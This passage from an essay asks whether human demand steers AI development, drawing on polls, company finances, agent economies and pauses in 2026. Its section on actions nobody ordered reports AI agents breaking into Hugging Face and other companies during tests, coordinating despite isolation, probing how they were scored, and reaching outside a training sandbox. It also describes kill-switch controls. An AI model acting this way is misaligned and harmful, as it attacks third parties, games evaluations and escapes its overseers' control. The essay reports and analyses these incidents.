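Even a brief effect can matter if it comes just before a purchase or a vote, and some people talk to chatbots every day. If the effect on opinions faded at a steady rate, it would halve about every three and a half months, so a second conversation a week later would come long before the first had worn off. The steady rate is an assumption, however, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also paid people for their attention, which would be expensive for an advertiser. An opinion about policy or a gift of a few pence is also different from a lasting desire for a product.

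Competition between persuaders may offer less protection than Hayek expected. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute use the same AI systems, the companies that supply them could affect the outcome by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Polls can measure opinion on a technology's overall direction, which people cannot express by buying or not buying a product. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked American adults about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) also reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise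 keeping AI under human control. Only about half considered it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and slightly fewer considered it highly important to compete with China.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But 50 per cent said it was good for them personally, and 49 per cent said it was bad. So at least 7 per cent think AI is good for them but bad for society, and the figure could be much higher. If the Associated Press poll describes the same public, at least 14 per cent think AI is good for them but is developing too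 fast.

A person can consistently think AI is moving too fast and still use it, just as a driver can want a lower speed limit for everyone and still drive at the current one. Hundreds of millions of people around the world use chatbots each week, so presumably some of those who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast are among them. But they are selective about what they use it for. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that only 21 per cent of respondents in the Associated Press poll used or planned to use AI for information about a candidate or ballot issue. This is one specialised use, so the figure doesn't show how many of the worried respondents use AI at work or at home.

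Young adults, who are generally the most likely to use chatbots, are also the most worried about AI. Seventy per cent of those under 30 thought it was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 or older. We would expect this if many young adults used AI only to keep up with one another, but also if they used it gladly and worried about finding a first job.

Poll answers also have weaknesses. Respondents did not have to say which medical advances or cheaper services they would wait longer for. The polls also followed months of warnings from the heads of AI companies and news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers. Opinions formed in response to such coverage may fade, as they did after the persuasion experiments.

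Even people with settled opinions may have no obvious way to act on them. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job, told the pollsters' reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He could vote for a party that promised to slow AI down, but 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither main party to handle AI better.

### Which wants should count as human demand

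The claim that technology depends on human demand requires only that people spend money on it. A reluctant customer's money pays for electricity and chips just as well as an enthusiastic one's, so a company can survive on customers who wish it didn't exist. The claim that people steer technology also requires their spending to reflect what they want. In the demand argument, "demand" often means spending in the explanation of why machines keep running, but people's wishes in the conclusion that the machines will go on serving them.

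Purchases are still worth taking seriously because people give something up to make them, know fairly well what they are getting and can often choose differently next month. But people buy in response to what others have already done, and rich people buy more. In a poll, everybody has an equal say and can be asked about the outcome as a whole, but respondents don't have to live with their answers.

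The students' choice about switching off everyone's account avoids several of these problems because it concerned a joint outcome and involved money. It is therefore a better guide than sales or polls to what people would choose if they could decide together. But about 40 per cent of TikTok users did not put a negative value on the platform, and a ban that suited the majority could take away something this minority enjoyed. An average in dollars can also give more weight to students with more money, since they can offer more. A vote would count students equally, but it would ignore how strongly each of them felt.

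Researchers could run the same experiment with AI by asking law students how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots for a term, and then how much they would accept or pay for the whole class to give them up. If students wanted a lot of money to stop alone but would pay for everyone to stop, much of their demand would come from a collective trap. If they wanted a lot of money in both cases, they would value the chatbots for themselves. Those who still thought AI was developing too fast would then probably be worried about something other than their classmates' use of it, such as their future jobs or the risk of losing control of AI.

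## Who has directed AI development in 2025 and 2026

A student who uses a chatbot gladly and one who uses it only to keep up with classmates both help pay for AI. Their choices give people more influence if AI can change society only as fast as people adopt it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption does set the pace and that this leaves people time to stay in control.

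"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. It describes present-day AI as a normal technology, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends treating it as one. The paper argues that both hopeful and gloomy forecasters tend to treat AI almost as a separate species.

### How adoption can slow AI down

In slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces methods such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products such as AI code editors. Diffusion starts with early users, for instance people who make simple apps with AI, and continues as people and organisations adapt. He expects the transformative effects to take decades.

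If a laboratory takes one year to develop a medical AI model and hospitals take nine more to adapt to it, doubling the laboratory's speed shortens the process only from ten years to nine and a half. During those nine years, doctors, insurers and legislators can decide what the model may do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that a technology's social effects emerge from how people and the technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage, and the election manipulation that many expected has not happened. This is a good argument against a fixed path, but it gives little support to the claim that people collectively steer technology, because it's hard to steer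 towards or away from effects that nobody foresees.

A reply on LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that a gradual start does not make AI similar to past technologies. Its effects might arrive slowly at first and quickly later. Slow adoption also delays only the effects that depend on people outside the laboratory using AI. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals to adopt them, and a model can do damage during testing, before anyone has bought it.

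### Sales, and spending ahead of sales

Businesses have taken up AI more slowly than individuals have. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. However, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

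The AI companies' sales have grown much faster. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The figures in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.14 billion |
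| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

Slow adoption and fast-growing sales are compatible if a few customers buy a great deal. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and roughly 250 customers spent at least $10 million each over a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that most of the economy is adopting AI slowly, even though AI companies are growing very fast.

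Anthropic's history only partly supports the claim that technology arises from human demand. The company sold only $41 million worth of AI in 2023, two years after its founding, so investors were paying for its models long before customers paid much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who began as a biologist, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. Mowery and Rosenberg would not call that human want demand, because there was no product for patients to buy. Demand pull explains the company's recent growth better, since much of it comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work.

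Investors are still paying for computers that customers don't yet need. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion, whether or not it uses the computing power. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and reportedly grew by about 45 per cent in the third, which would put it at roughly $67 billion a year. The promised payments equal about four years of sales at that rate, but they extend well into the 2030s, so Anthropic could probably make them without growing much. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of sales.

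Amodei has said that if growth were fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". For example, a company with sales of $10 billion might expect $100 billion next year and order $70 billion of computing power. If sales reached only $50 billion, they would not cover the bill, even though they had grown fivefold.

Spending is also far ahead of sales across the industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's sales are near $70 billion a year. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell less than a fifth as much as those four companies invest. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the four also build for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, data centres last for years, and other companies also sell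 AI.

Some of the money invested in AI companies returns to the investors as sales. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic rents computers from both. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on renting the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales even though no outsider has bought anything. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its computing bill of $8.95 billion, so its customers' payments could cover that bill without investors' money, though not all its other expenses.

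These accounts support the claim that AI depends on human demand, but they also suggest that a loss of demand could take years to have its full effect. If customers stop using Anthropic's computers, the company must keep paying for them for as long as it can afford to, and lenders have financed chips that will exist even if sales fall. Investors may react sooner. In October, some valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. Investors in general were starting to doubt that data centres would earn enough soon enough. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in November, in the largest share offering on record.

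### AI agents as buyers

AI agents can search for products, negotiate and pay, so some purchases no longer involve a person at the moment of sale. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) treats demand for these agents as derived demand, meaning that people use them to get something else they want. For example, someone has an agent compile a price list for gas grills because they want a grill.

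Shahidi and colleagues call whoever deploys an agent its principal, which may be a consumer, a firm or an online platform. Principals use agents to make better decisions than they could alone, or to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with much less effort. On this view, a purchase by an agent is a human purchase, like one an assistant makes with the boss's credit card.

How well the purchase serves the principal depends on what the agent knows. Someone selling a house can easily explain that they want a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, too many to list. An agent's small mistakes about these preferences can add up, so demand for agents should depend heavily on how complicated people's wants are in each market.

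Shahidi and colleagues also warn that everybody may have good reason to use agents and still get a poor result overall, for example because of congestion. Suppose 100 people each apply for five of 100 similar jobs. Employers receive five applications each on average. If agents make applying take almost no effort, everyone applies for all 100 jobs, and each employer receives 100 applications. The number of jobs has not changed, but applicants without an agent are now at a disadvantage, and employers need agents to read the applications. Both sides buy more agents although neither may be better off, much as in a collective trap.

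The chapter leaves out superintelligence, so it does not address agents that pursue their own aims. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) considers what agents would need to trade independently. He writes that today's agents can't own assets, make binding agreements or receive payment directly. A person always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Ordinary payment systems don't suit agents either. If an agent bought a single answer from an AI model for $0.001, a processor that charges at least $0.30 per payment would add a fee of at least 300 times the price.

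Xu proposes a system based on blockchains, shared digital ledgers on which anyone can create an account without a passport. An agent would earn cryptocurrency by providing services and spend it on computing power and electricity, so it could maintain itself without human money.

The loop still depends partly on human demand. If the agent's customers are people, it depends on their demand in the same way as Scott Alexander's ride-hailing program. If its customers are other agents, those agents must earn money somewhere too. The owners of the computers and power stations accept cryptocurrency because they can exchange it for things they want.

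Xu's system would still make human control harder. He points out that people cannot supervise millions of agents by hand. Someone who gives an agent $1,000 to spend in payments of $0.001 can cap the total but cannot check each of the million purchases.

Nobody knows how much trade takes place without a human principal, though Xu's description of today's agents suggests it is close to zero. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, looked for signs that machines were taking over economic activity, using statistics on AI investment and adoption, industrial robots, and data centres' electricity use. They found the preconditions for this but did not directly measure full delegation to agents. Researchers would need comparable records of which tasks firms delegate and how often people override the results to study the effects properly, but no such records exist worldwide.

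### Actions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents put a lot of effort into something nobody had asked for. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, while OpenAI was testing their skill at cyberattacks. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

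METR also investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several other cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Meta reported that its Muse model had attacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access.

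These incidents are evidence that AI agents can do a great deal of work that serves no customer. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' demand for information seems to have come from their goal of scoring well, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. But the testers wanted the agents to attack something, though not a real company, so the incident is weaker evidence that agents would start an attack without such a task.

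The incidents also do not show that agents could keep running without people. OpenAI was paying for the computers and electricity, and it moved to contain the agents once it knew what they had done. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents had their own income or power supply. But people can withdraw support only from activity they know about. Anthropic's review in July found break-ins dating back to April, and a more capable system might stay hidden for longer.

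People can also notice a problem and still be slow to act. In September, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to prevent this. A monitoring system raised an alarm and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically, as it was expected to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

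OpenAI has since introduced a system called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce output, so stopping a model does not depend on the model complying. OpenAI says a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, if Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it works again. That rule already applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

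Control Room makes it easier to cut off a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers. It doesn't stop a model from attempting something harmful, and a person or a monitoring AI system still has to decide to intervene.

### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was doing so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. It paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

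After the September incident, it again paused work on its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

These decisions count against the idea that AI companies cannot stop, since OpenAI held back despite an obvious incentive to continue. But customers had not refused to buy, and no regulator had ordered a pause. OpenAI's own managers and researchers made the decisions, and they also decided when to start again. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September, days after restarting its largest run.

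### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends partly on how close its competitors are.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. It warned that commercial incentives could encourage a race to the bottom. But Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus in October and concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. In his reading, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

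A month later, Anthropic did slow down at least a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it would postpone training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

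Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay could cut its lead nearly in half. But a later start might not delay the finished model by as much. Anthropic had also released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. According to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially so soon after a stock market debut, but investors evidently did not panic.

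Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is infeasible because others would continue, which is competitive selection, and undesirable because he expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. If he is right about the benefits, some of what looks like competitive pressure is a choice Anthropic would make anyway. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

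He believes Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour by competing with them. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell those companies why, and says the companies then take more interest in the practice. If so, skilled workers have an influence that ordinary customers lack. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that it could set an example just as well from second place.

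### Governments as customers and regulators

Polls in the autumn found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but the White House did not try to slow it. In late September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

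In February the administration also put pressure on Anthropic by designating it a risk to the military's supply chain, in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and by October one judge had ruled in its favour and another had sided with the government in a narrower case. The Pentagon's wishes are human demand too, but they conflicted with a restriction Anthropic wanted to keep.

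Members of the public who bought Anthropic shares in November may have little say in what the company builds. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of share.

Amodei now wants a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train advanced models, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and let regulators block both training and release. Like the penalty in the fishing bay, it would apply to competing companies alike, so none would fall behind by being careful. Congress might be more receptive after January 2027, when the Democrats take control. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind. Unless China agreed to slow down too, American companies could therefore slow down for perhaps a year before losing their lead.
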